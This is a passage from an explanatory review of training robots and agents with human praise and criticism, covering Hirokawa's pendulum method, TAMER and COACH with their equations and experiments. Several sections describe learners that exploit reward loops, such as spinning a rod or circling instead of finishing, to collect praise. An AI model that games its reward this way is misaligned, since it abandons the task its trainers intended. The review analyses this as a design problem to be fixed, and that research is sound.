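Suppose the window contains five states, the reward starts at zero everywhere, and each state lies at the centre of its own bump with no overlap. With *R* = 1, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the latest state gets a reward of 0.5, and the earlier ones get 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and about 0.205. The reward now rises in the direction the rod was moving. If the rod was moving towards the goal, the reward also rises towards the goal, and praise for a slightly higher swing extends that slope. In the simulation, Hirokawa found that coaching had built a continuous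 reward from the starting position to the goal, which the goal-only reward lacked.

A "bad" works differently. For every state in the window, the algorithm finds the bumps centred within a distance *d* and clears them:

if ‖*x*ₖ − μᵢ‖ ≤ *d*, then *w*ᵢ = 0.

It does the same to the weights that hold the robot's estimated values and its learned movements, so the robot goes back to acting at random in that region. Hirokawa's reasons for this rule are that it can free a robot that has settled into a poor habit and that it lets coaches quickly undo praise they regret.

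Under this rule, "bad" erases what the weights have stored instead of adding a penalty. One "bad" can remove what ten "good" signals built up, but repeating it immediately does not change the weights any further. A coach therefore cannot mark a state as worse than one that nobody has commented on. A "bad" signal also erases anything useful that the robot had learned in that region from the initial reward.

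Between signals, the robot learns by an actor-critic method. One part, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and the other, the actor, chooses how to move the joint. Both use the same kind of bumps as the reward:

*V*(*x*) = Σₖ *z*ₖ*b*ₖ(*x*) and *u*(*x*) = Σₖ *v*ₖ*b*ₖ(*x*) + noise.

The noise makes the robot try slightly different movements. After each step the robot calculates δ = *r*(*x*ₜ) + γ*V*(*x*ₜ) − *V*(*x*ₜ₋₁) and adjusts both sets of weights:

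*z*ₖ ← *z*ₖ + αδ*b*ₖ(*x*),

*v*ₖ ← *v*ₖ + βδ*u*(*x*)*b*ₖ(*x*),

where β is the actor's learning rate. If a step turns out better than expected, δ is positive and the actor pushes harder in the direction it has just pushed.

A "good" from the coach affects the actor only through the reward function, so the robot continues to learn from it after the coach stops giving feedback. Hirokawa contrasts this with earlier systems in which a person's signal replaced the usual reward. In his view, those systems could not infer the wider intention behind individual signals and build it into the reward.

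### Two coaches who succeeded and one who did not

Three people coached the continuous version in simulation, for 100 attempts each, or 50 minutes of pendulum time. Here the score was the total time the rod spent within 5 degrees of upright, as in the comparison of hand-made rewards. Without a coach, the robot never swung the rod up to the target angle. Two of the coaches greatly improved the result, but the third made no clear difference.

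The third coach had mostly praised vigorous swings. This was reasonable while the robot could not yet lift the rod, but according to Hirokawa the robot overlearned the lesson. It kept spinning the rod and could not hold it upright.

The bicycle that circled its starting point had much the same problem. The coach praised a step toward the goal, but the algorithm recorded the states in that step as worth visiting for their own sake. A rod that spins once a second passes through those states 30 times in an attempt, while one that swings up and stays there soon leaves them. Potential-based shaping would cancel the gain from each full turn, but here the reward is attached to the states, so the robot can collect it again on every pass. The formula for the continuous version also doesn't make praise fade over time, so early praise keeps its full effect until a "bad" clears it or later updates change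 it. The wide time window may have made this worse, because praise for a fast swing covers so much of the turn.

The coach could have used "bad" to clear the unwanted reward, and Hirokawa reports that coaches did use it for this. Grüneberg and Suzuki blame the failure on "too many negative feedbacks" and say the robot could not process feedback that was mostly negative. The two explanations may describe different stages of the same session. If praise had taught the robot to spin, a coach would naturally respond with a run of "bad" signals, each of which would erase some of the robot's ability to swing the rod. Without a count of the signals and their timing, it is impossible to tell how much the praise and the negative feedback each contributed.

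Either way, the algorithm did not interpret the signals as the coach intended. People often say "good" to mean "better than before", and a later method, COACH, is based on that observation.

### Less than a second on the real arm

Hirokawa repeated the continuous experiment on the real arm and concluded that coaching greatly improved learning there too. The plot of the results needs careful reading because its vertical axis runs from 0 to 1 second, while those for the simulation run from 0 to 20 seconds. It covers about 20 attempts, compared with 100 in simulation.

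If the attempts lasted 30 seconds, as they did in simulation, the coached robot kept the rod near upright for at most one second in 30. It could have done this without balancing the rod, just by spinning it, which counted as failure in the simulation. The target range covers 10 of the 360 degrees in a circle, so a rod spinning at a steady speed is inside it for one thirty-sixth of the time, or 0.83 seconds per attempt. A real rod tends to slow down near the top, which would give it slightly longer.

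The hardware result may still be an improvement, since a robot that never lifts the rod scores zero. Together with the earlier test on the real arm, it suggests that a coach can help a robot swing the rod up within a few minutes of practice. The evidence for balancing comes from the simulation. Hirokawa's published summary of the thesis (2014) covers the three simulated sessions and omits the hardware run.

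### What three coaches can show

In the simulation, this learner made no progress in 100 attempts with the uncoached reward, but it learned the task in the same number of attempts with signals from two different people. Binary feedback can therefore carry enough information to make a task learnable, even when it arrives late and refers to half a second of movement.

It is much harder to say how often coaching would work. Two of the three coaches succeeded, and even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 9 to 99 per cent. Hirokawa shows one learning curve for each coach, and because the learner explores at random, the same person might do better or worse on another day. Hirokawa acknowledges that women, or people of other ages, might have different delays from the four men in the timing test, and that the coaches differed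 in what they chose to reward. The second difference is partly intentional. Hirokawa and Suzuki reported in an earlier journal paper, *教示者による学習支援に基づくエージェントのオンライン行動獲得* (廣川 and 鈴木, 2010), that an agent could learn different reward functions from people's instructions, but a method that adapts to its coach will also pick up a coach's poor strategy.

The comparison with uncoached learning also does not show how much human judgement contributed. Hirokawa did not compare the coaches with the hand-made reward defined everywhere, which would have shown how close they came to a good formula. He did not test a simple program that sent "good" whenever the rod swung higher than before, either. If such a program had done as well as the two successful coaches, the benefit would have come from frequent rewards and not from anything only a person could see.

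### Tasks with stages

Hirokawa limits the method to tasks in which the robot can move smoothly and continuously from the starting state to the goal. It is not meant for tasks with subgoals, where the robot must pass through particular states first.

The difficulty arises when a search robot has to fetch a key from the end of a corridor and bring it back to a locked door. On the way out, the coach's praise builds a reward that rises towards the far end of the corridor. Once the robot has the key, this reward draws it away from the door. If the coach then says "bad", the algorithm erases the slope that the robot will need on its next attempt. The consistency check does not help, because the coach's signals conflict even though both are correct.

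The designer could solve this case by including in the robot's state whether it has the key, just as Ng and colleagues made their potential depend on the number of flags already collected, but would need to know about the key beforehand. Hirokawa suggests dividing such a task into parts, each with its own learner, and coaching the robot within each part, but did not test this. Somebody would still have to decide where to divide the task, and in a damaged building that may not be clear until the robot is inside.

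## TAMER: learning to predict the coach's judgement

In 2006, 18 people used only praise and criticism to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal describe the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. The robot, Sophie, worked in a video-game kitchen and had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven, in that order. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each.

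Participants dragged the mouse up to send the robot a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could not tell it what to do. They received between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could make by itself after training. The robot used Q-learning with γ = 0.75 and treated the messages as ordinary reward. It automatically lost a point, and the attempt ended, if it caused one of a few disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven.

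All but one of the participants succeeded, although a software error interrupted four sessions. The stages caused less trouble than they would have in Hirokawa's method, probably because the robot's state included the contents of the bowl. The participants had no training in how to teach the robot, but their mean rating of their experience with machine learning was 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average.

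### Hints, encouragement and changes of method

Participants could also click on an object to attach a message to it. The instructions described all messages as feedback, so these messages should have referred to the object the robot had just used. Eight participants directed fewer than half of them at that object. Fifteen of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had not used it yet, so the praise could only be a hint to pick it up. Najar and Chetouani distinguish such hints about future actions, which they call guidance, from feedback on past actions. Sophie's algorithm did not make this distinction, so it treated a hint about the bowl as a reward for whatever the robot had just done.

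On average, 69.8 per cent of the messages were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still making many mistakes, so its progress does not explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have concluded that the robot was ignoring their criticism, because a Q-learning robot does not visibly react to it. The researchers planned a new version in which the robot would undo its last action after a negative message.

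People adjusted their teaching to the learner, whereas an ordinary reward function stays fixed during training. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. Participants said they had realised that their feedback was working even when the robot did not respond at once. Many also stopped attaching messages to objects after noticing that it made no difference, since the algorithm ignored which object they had clicked.

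### Why praise can keep a robot from finishing

If people mostly praise, a robot that adds up their praise can fall into the same kind of loop as the bicycle that circled its starting point. Suppose a coach gives 1 for every step towards the goal and says nothing when the robot steps back. The robot is standing next to the goal, and reaching it ends the attempt. If it steps back and forward for ever instead, then with γ = 0.99 it can expect

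0 + 0.99 + 0 + 0.99³ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7.

The coach would have to give 50 points for the final step to make finishing more attractive than the loop. With the kitchen robot's γ of 0.75, the loop is worth only about 1.7, so 2 points are enough. With γ = 0, the robot compares 1 for entering the goal with 0 for stepping back, so it enters.

A coach could cancel the loop, as potential-based shaping does, by criticising each step back about as strongly as they praised each step forward, but few people teach like this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone studied records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, including eight whose Tetris programs could not clear ten lines in a game, and the other gave equal amounts. Knox and Stone call the resulting loops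 "positive circuits".

### Fitting a model of the coach

Knox, who later led the audit of driving rewards, had already proposed a method without this incentive in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). The method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that a coach judges an action partly by what it will lead to. A driving instructor who says "bad" when a car moves into the left lane may be thinking of the right turn ahead. If the judgement already includes the long-term consequences, the robot doesn't need to add up future judgements as well.

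TAMER therefore learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts how the coach would judge action *a* in state *s*. In each state the robot takes the action with the highest prediction:

*a* = argmax *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*).

This is reinforcement learning with γ = 0. The robot does not use the task's own reward even if there is one, so the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a replacement for the reward function.

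In the original version, a list of numbers *f*, the features, describes each state and action, and each feature has a weight. The prediction is the weighted sum *w* · *f*. When the coach sends a signal *h*, the algorithm compares it with the prediction and corrects the weights:

*w* ← *w* + α(*h* − *w* · *f*)*f*.

Suppose an action has a single feature with a value of 1, the predicted judgement is 0.2 and α is 0.5. A "good" worth 1 raises the prediction to 0.6, a second raises it to 0.8 and a third to 0.9. More praise moves it closer to 1 but never past it, because the prediction estimates the coach's typical judgement rather than the sum of the judgements.

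If the coach sends nothing, the weights stay the same, since the coach may be looking away or may have left satisfied. The robot continues to act on its last predictions. It usually needs no random exploration, because a coach who dislikes an action can criticise it until the robot predicts a better judgement for another action. This fails when the coach has not thought of the best action.

The algorithm also has to allow for reaction time. Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to one recent step, and they give every step *t* a credit *cₜ*, the probability that it was the one the coach meant. The credits add up to 1. The algorithm then uses the weighted average of the features,

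*F* = Σₜ *cₜfₜ*,

in place of *f* in the update. For the hill-climbing car, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely, and the car took an action about every 0.15 seconds. If a signal arrives at the end of a step, that step gets no credit because nobody reacts so fast. The step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

Like TAMER, Hirokawa's method spread each signal over several moments. But his pendulum could collect reward each time it passed through a praised state, while a TAMER robot gains nothing by returning to one.

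### Tetris and a hill

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks with known scores, which the trainers saw but the algorithm did not use. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. In Tetris, the program chose where to place each piece and placed less than one per second, so trainers could judge every placement separately. Nine people trained it, and after two practice runs, their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game.

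| Method | Lines in game 3 | Best result | Games needed for best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The figures for the other methods come from earlier publications. None of the three strongest had learned anything by game 100, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the coached programs. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further. The coached programs could hardly play better than their trainers could judge, and few people can tell which of two good placements will matter 10,000 pieces later.

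The other task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Nineteen people each trained three cars for 20 attempts, with the first car as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with those of Sarsa, a standard algorithm similar to Q-learning. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over three attempts and another to do well over 20.

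On average, the coached cars did better than the quick version of Sarsa throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 attempts for the first five attempts and then performed about as well as it did. Over all 20 attempts, the coached cars spent less time in total reaching the top. The five best trainers' cars consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

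The comparison somewhat favored Sarsa, because Knox and Stone tried at least 50 rounds of parameter settings for it and the results leave out the practice attempts this required. They conclude that coaching produces a good policy sooner, while a well-tuned autonomous learner reaches a higher peak after many more attempts. A robot that could damage itself or injure somebody in each attempt might never reach that peak.

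### Five behaviours on a physical robot

In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. Every few seconds, Nexi turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still. The learner received only the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could move. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for approval and another for disapproval.

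| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, approach it and stop close by | 27.3 |
| Conversational distance | Approach and stop about 60 centimetres away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still with the object in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it | 7.3 |

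The robot learned all five behaviours in less than an hour of active training altogether. The trainer approved of different actions for each behaviour, and nobody changed the algorithm or wrote a reward function in between. To predict the trainer's judgement, the algorithm averaged the signals for the same action in the most similar positions it had recorded. It also moved predictions towards zero when those positions were far from the current one, so that a few early criticisms would not make the robot avoid an action in every position.

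Many earlier sessions failed, almost always because the trainer misread what the robot was doing or sensing. Nexi took a moment to start moving after it chose an action, so the trainer's signals could be applied to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues lengthened the actions to make them easier to judge. More often, the object left the range of the tracking cameras. The robot kept acting on the object's last known position, and the trainer criticised behaviour that was correct for that position. After the researchers added an alarm for this, the four remaining behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions.

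The first author was the only trainer, and he had more practice and a better strategy for the four later behaviours, so the training times are weak evidence of how quickly beginners could train the robot. The task also had only two state features and four actions. Even so, the failures are relevant to larger robots. A coach judges what a person can see, but the algorithm links that judgement to what the robot's sensors detect. A driverless car, for example, would learn the wrong lesson from praise for slowing down near a cyclist it had not detected.

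### Looking one step ahead or many

A TAMER robot predicts which action its coach would approve of, but it has no separate representation of the goal. If something blocks its usual route, it may need more coaching. A robot that maximised future praise could in principle find another route, provided it did not get stuck repeating a loop of actions that earned praise.

Knox and Stone tested how serious the loops were by having a conventional learner maximise the feedback predicted by models of 19 Mountain Car trainers, using different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced a car that never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed, the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The failing cars collected more predicted praise than successful ones. However, the trainers had been coaching short-sighted learners and might have responded differently to far-sighted ones.

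Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment with 42 people, who used "reward" and "punishment" keys to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. Each group's robots used a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Robots reached the goal less often at higher discount factors, and the difference between 0 and 1 was clear (*p* = 0.0006) even though each group had only seven to ten people. In 35 of the 42 models of feedback, the robot could keep gaining net reward forever by repeating some loop.

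Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, avoided this problem by moving the robot back to the start when it reached the goal, while the algorithm treated the attempt as continuing. Reaching the goal then led to more praise instead of cutting it off. With this change, robots succeeded about equally often at every discount factor below 1, in groups of 20 to 23 people.

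Of the 19 long-term learners (γ = 0.99) that had mastered the route, 18 could also reach the goal from all ten test squares off the route. When the researchers blocked the route, nine of the 19 found another way, but none of the successful robots with γ below 0.9 did. Coaches did not have to teach the nine a detour, because these robots had learned from the feedback which place was valuable.

This worked in a world of only 30 squares. The algorithm, VI-TAMER, had a model of where every action led and updated the value of every square about 40 times per step. No robot could do this for every possible traffic situation. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that concentrated on squares near the robot, as methods for large tasks usually do, success fell sharply. The algorithm valued places where the robot had received praise above places it had never visited, so the robot tended to stay near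 them. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for applications and long-term learning as a subject for research.

### Adding a task reward

The Tetris results suggest using a coach to reach a reasonable policy and the game's own score to improve on it. Knox and Stone proposed dividing the work this way in 2009, and later found in experiments that human feedback was still useful when a task reward was also available.

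The kitchen robot simply added the two signals together, which can bring back the praise loops. A robot can avoid this by learning *Q* from the task reward alone and using the model of the coach only when it chooses an action:

*a* = argmax [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + β*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*)].

β sets the coach's influence and can shrink over time. Suppose one action has a *Q* of 3.0 and a predicted judgement of 1, while another has a *Q* of 3.2 and a predicted judgement of 0. With β = 1, the robot takes the first action, which the coach prefers, because it scores 4.0 against 3.2. With β = 0.1, it takes the second, which scores 3.2 against 3.1. Praise affects which experiences the robot has, but it is not part of the total that *Q* estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes another method, Advise, from 2013, which treats each signal as a label for the right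 or wrong action and combines the labels with what the robot learns by itself.

Reducing the coach's influence makes sense in Tetris, where the score is exactly what the player wants to maximise. In driving, it would gradually return control to a reward function that may score a crash higher than staying parked. The coach cannot be phased out this way when their job is to supply what the reward function omits.

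### From features to images

TAMER's early versions relied on a designer to choose useful features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, published at a conference in 2018, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that read the screen of the Atari game Bowling. The network adjusted its predictions to reduce the error

*c*[*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *h*]²

for each recent step, where *c* was again the probability that the signal referred to that step. They allowed for delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds. The program stored past signals and reused them, so that each one contributed to many updates.

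After 15 minutes of feedback, the program played better than people did, often including its own trainer. A trainer's skill at the game therefore doesn't limit what the program can learn, as long as the trainer can recognise good play. Other deep reinforcement learning methods had scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. Before the 15 minutes of feedback, however, Warnell and colleagues had already trained the part of the network that processes images, using screens from random play.

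Later researchers adapted these methods to continuous actions and inconsistent feedback, according to *CREW* (2024), which describes a platform for such experiments. In *GUIDE* (2024), the coach gives a continuous rating instead of separate signals. The system uses the ratings as a reward and trains a model to keep supplying them after the coach leaves. The results depended strongly on the coach, and people who did better on certain cognitive tests trained much better agents.

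A coach's standards change during a session, so a rating of 0.4 in the first minute may not mean the same as a 0.4 in the tenth. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) therefore compares ratings only within a short period and records which behaviour the coach rated higher. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that coaches expect more as the robot improves, and they chose a learning rule that could gradually adapt to such changes. But TAMER still assumes that the judgement depends only on the state and the action, and COACH drops this assumption.

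## COACH: feedback that depends on current behaviour

A driving instructor may praise a beginner for a slow, clumsy lane change and criticise an experienced pupil for the same manoeuvre. TAMER would average the two judgements. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. It also introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm for learning from this kind of feedback.

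Several researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. They may be responding to the robot's improvement, since a robot that already performs well has little left to improve, or they may just be getting tired. A better test would have people rate the same step at the same point in training, after seeing different earlier behaviour from the learner.

### One step, three dogs

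MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route around them.

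Participants rated every step the dog took, using a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, praise and treats on the positive side, and "Do Nothing" at zero. The ratings had no effect, because the researchers had programmed all three of the dog's walks. On the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. On the third, every dog took the alright route, so all participants rated the same opening step from the same square.

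| First two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The three groups gave different ratings (*p* < 0.01 in a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares several groups by rank). Their ratings should have been similar if people judged only the state and the action. People with a formerly bad dog rated the step higher than either of the other groups (*p* < 0.01 for both, after correction for multiple comparisons). The ratings for alright and good dogs did not differ clearly.

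There is less evidence that people actually praised the improving dog. The test against zero gave *Z* = 1.71, which is significant at the 5 per cent level only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give *p* ≈ 0.09. The mean was 9.8, but half the group gave 24 or more, so the other half must have averaged below zero. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state the number of participants when they report the results. They had also told participants how well the dog had learned the task so far, which may have encouraged participants to judge it by that standard.

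### Praise measured against habit

Trainers in behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology behind much animal training, learn to adjust their feedback to the learner's current behaviour. They praise a good action less as the learner adopts it, which saves effort and means that nobody has to declare the training finished. They give stronger feedback for larger changes to show which behaviour matters most. They also praise an imperfect action if it improves on the learner's habits, and criticise the same action once the learner can do better. This guides the learner long before it would produce the correct behaviour by chance.

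MacGlashan and colleagues showed that all three strategies follow from the advantage, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Suppose a robot can take three actions in some state, with *Q* values of 0, 5 and 10. *V* is the average of these values, weighted by how often the robot takes each action.

| What the robot usually does | *V* | Feedback for worst action | Feedback for middle action | Feedback for best action |
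|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the middle and best actions equally often | 7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action receives feedback of about +5 while the robot usually takes the worst action, and about −5 once it usually takes the best. Praise for the best action falls from 10 to 0 as the robot adopts it. In every row, the size of the feedback matches how much better or worse the action is than what the robot usually does.

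Feedback of this kind also avoids the loops that trapped the bicycle rider. If actions have predictable effects, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward *r* plus γ*V*(*s*′), so the advantage is

*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

This is the task's own reward plus a potential-based bonus, with *V* as the potential. As long as *V* doesn't change, a robot that circles can collect net praise only if circling is better, by the task's reward, than its usual behaviour.

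The dog ratings only partly match this formula. The advantage of the alright step should be positive for a bad dog, zero for an alright dog and negative for a good dog, but people gave the alright dog −18.3 for doing what it had always done. They had seen an example of the good dog, so they may have compared the two, or lost patience after two walks without progress.

The advantage also assumes that the learner takes one new step and then behaves as before. A bad dog that did this after stepping left might still have walked through the green, but the people who praised the step probably took it as the start of a better route. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites the study as showing that trainers reward improvement over the learner's current competence. The experiment supports that, but does not establish that the ratings equal the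 advantage.

### A person in place of the critic

COACH stores the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, θ, which determine the probability π(*s*, *a*) of each action in each state. It belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly change θ a little in the direction that most increases the expected discounted reward, ρ. Sutton and colleagues had shown in 1999 that this direction is

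∇ρ = Σₛ *d*(*s*) Σₐ ∇π(*s*, *a*) *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here ∇ describes how a quantity responds to a small change in each number in θ, and *d*(*s*) is how often the policy visits state *s*, with later visits discounted. The formula favours actions with high values and gives the most weight to the states the robot visits most.

The robot cannot add up every state and action, but it can estimate the sum from its own experience. It takes each action with probability π(*s*, *a*), so common actions would count too often unless the algorithm divided by that probability. One step of experience therefore gives the update

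Δθ = α [∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)] *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The algorithm can subtract *V*(*s*) from *Q*(*s*, *a*) to get the advantage without changing the average update. The probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. This means that any amount subtracted equally from every action cancels out on average. Poole and Lee (2021) explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that this subtraction makes the updates vary less.

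An ordinary actor-critic learner estimates the advantage with its critic. As in Hirokawa's pendulum, the critic calculates δ from the reward and the change in estimated value. COACH has no reward function and no critic. The coach's feedback, *f*, takes the place of the advantage:

Δθ = α [∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)] *f*.

Suppose a robot chooses left or right with equal probability. It stores a preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes actions with higher preferences more likely. With α = 0.5, a "good" worth 1 after a left turn adds 0.25 to the preference for left and subtracts 0.25 from the preference for right. The probability of turning left rises from 50 to 62 per cent, and a second "good" raises it to 71 per cent. If the first signal had been a "bad" worth −1, the probability would have fallen from 50 to 38 per cent.

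### When COACH converges

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges if, on average,

*f* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *v*(*s*),

where *v* can be any function that depends on the state but not on the action. Feedback equal to the advantage satisfies this condition, and so does feedback equal to *Q* itself. Nobody has to write down the reward function behind *Q*, as long as the coach's judgements behave as if they came from one.

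The result is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy would improve it, though a very different policy might be much better. For example, a search robot could perfect its route through one corridor when the other corridor was shorter.

The condition allows for random errors, since they cancel out on average. It also allows a coach to be stricter in some situations than in others, as long as the coach lowers the ratings of all actions in the same situation by the same amount. The rating of −18.3 for the alright dog would therefore do no harm if people had also taken 18.3 points off every other possible first step. The experiment cannot show whether they would have, because it compared ratings of only one step.

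A coach who misjudges what the robot will do next is likely to misjudge the advantage too, because the advantage depends on the robot's future behaviour under its present policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a coach would have to "peer inside" the learner to know the advantage exactly, so the coach estimates it by watching the robot. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that E-COACH, a revised version of COACH, converges under advantage feedback.

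### Running it in real time

Real-time COACH deals with late signals in two ways. It assigns each signal to the action taken *d* steps earlier, and it keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of what the robot has done. At every step, the algorithm updates the trace *e* and then the policy:

*e* ← λ*e* + ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*),

θ ← θ + α*f e*.

Here *s* and *a* are the state and action from *d* steps earlier, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the record fades. If the coach does nothing, *f* is zero and the policy stays the same. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) also points out that trainers do not have to respond at every step. To give a stronger signal, the coach presses the button several times quickly, and the algorithm adds up the presses.

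On their physical robot, MacGlashan and colleagues set *d* to 6 steps of 33 milliseconds, or about 0.2 seconds. Human delays usually range from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so *d* matches the shortest delays and the trace accounts for longer ones. For ordinary signals they used λ = 0.95, which halves the weight of an action about every 0.45 seconds. If the coach takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the action they meant still receives about 40 per cent of the full weight.

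The coach could also give a larger reward of +4, which used a separate trace with λ = 0.9999. This trace takes almost four minutes to decay by half, so unless the program clears it, the reward applies to nearly everything the robot has done in a short session. The coach can use this reward to praise a whole sequence of actions, but it also reinforces any mistakes in the sequence.

### Three learners, three kinds of feedback

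Before turning to the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated grid of 8 by 5 squares. The learner started in one corner and had to reach the corner at the other end of the long side, while avoiding the six squares between them. The researchers wrote three coaching programs, each of which gave feedback in its own way, and ran each combination of coach and learner 99 times.

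| Simulated coach | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the task's reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable with λ = 0.9, but slower than Q-learning |
| Also gives +1 for every correct action | Poor, because it looped to avoid finishing | Best by a small margin | Good |
| Gives the exact advantage | Mostly poor; 14 per cent of runs still failed after 100 attempts | 29 per cent of runs never reached the goal within the limit | Best |

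Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH worked with all three kinds once it had a trace. This helps a designer who doesn't know how a particular coach will behave.

The last row is weak evidence about human coaches, because the program calculated the advantage from the task's reward and the learner's exact policy, which no person could do. The 29 per cent also may not apply to Knox and Stone's version of TAMER, which moves its estimate towards each signal. The version tested instead added a fraction of each signal to its estimate, according to MacGlashan and colleagues' equation.

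### Five behaviours in under two minutes each

The physical robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it moved forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The researchers designed image features that measured how much of each part of the picture matched the colours of a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder. The trainer, one of the researchers, could not see these measurements and gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller.

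| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when far from it and back away when near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Turn away from the ball when far from it and back away when near | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
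| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train with COACH, including the time spent checking that it worked. The researchers used the same settings throughout. Nexi's training times with TAMER are not comparable, because Nexi chose an action only every few seconds.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. For "alternate", they first trained the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close to it, then did the same with the cylinder. When they put both objects in the room, the robot moved back and forth between them. This task has subgoals, which Hirokawa's method could not handle, but the TurtleBot only had to react correctly to whatever was in front of the camera, without remembering a sequence.

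The trainer used a method from animal training for "cylinder navigation". They taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then gave the +4 reward. COACH used a slow-fading trace to apply the reward to the whole approach, and the robot could then find the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed here because it assigned each signal only to actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

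TAMER also kept forgetting, so when the trainer taught it something new, they had to repeat feedback for decisions it had already learned. In "alternate", it lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran a separate test to show the cause. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used many rapid presses, which added up to a large signal, to teach it to stay still, and then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward.

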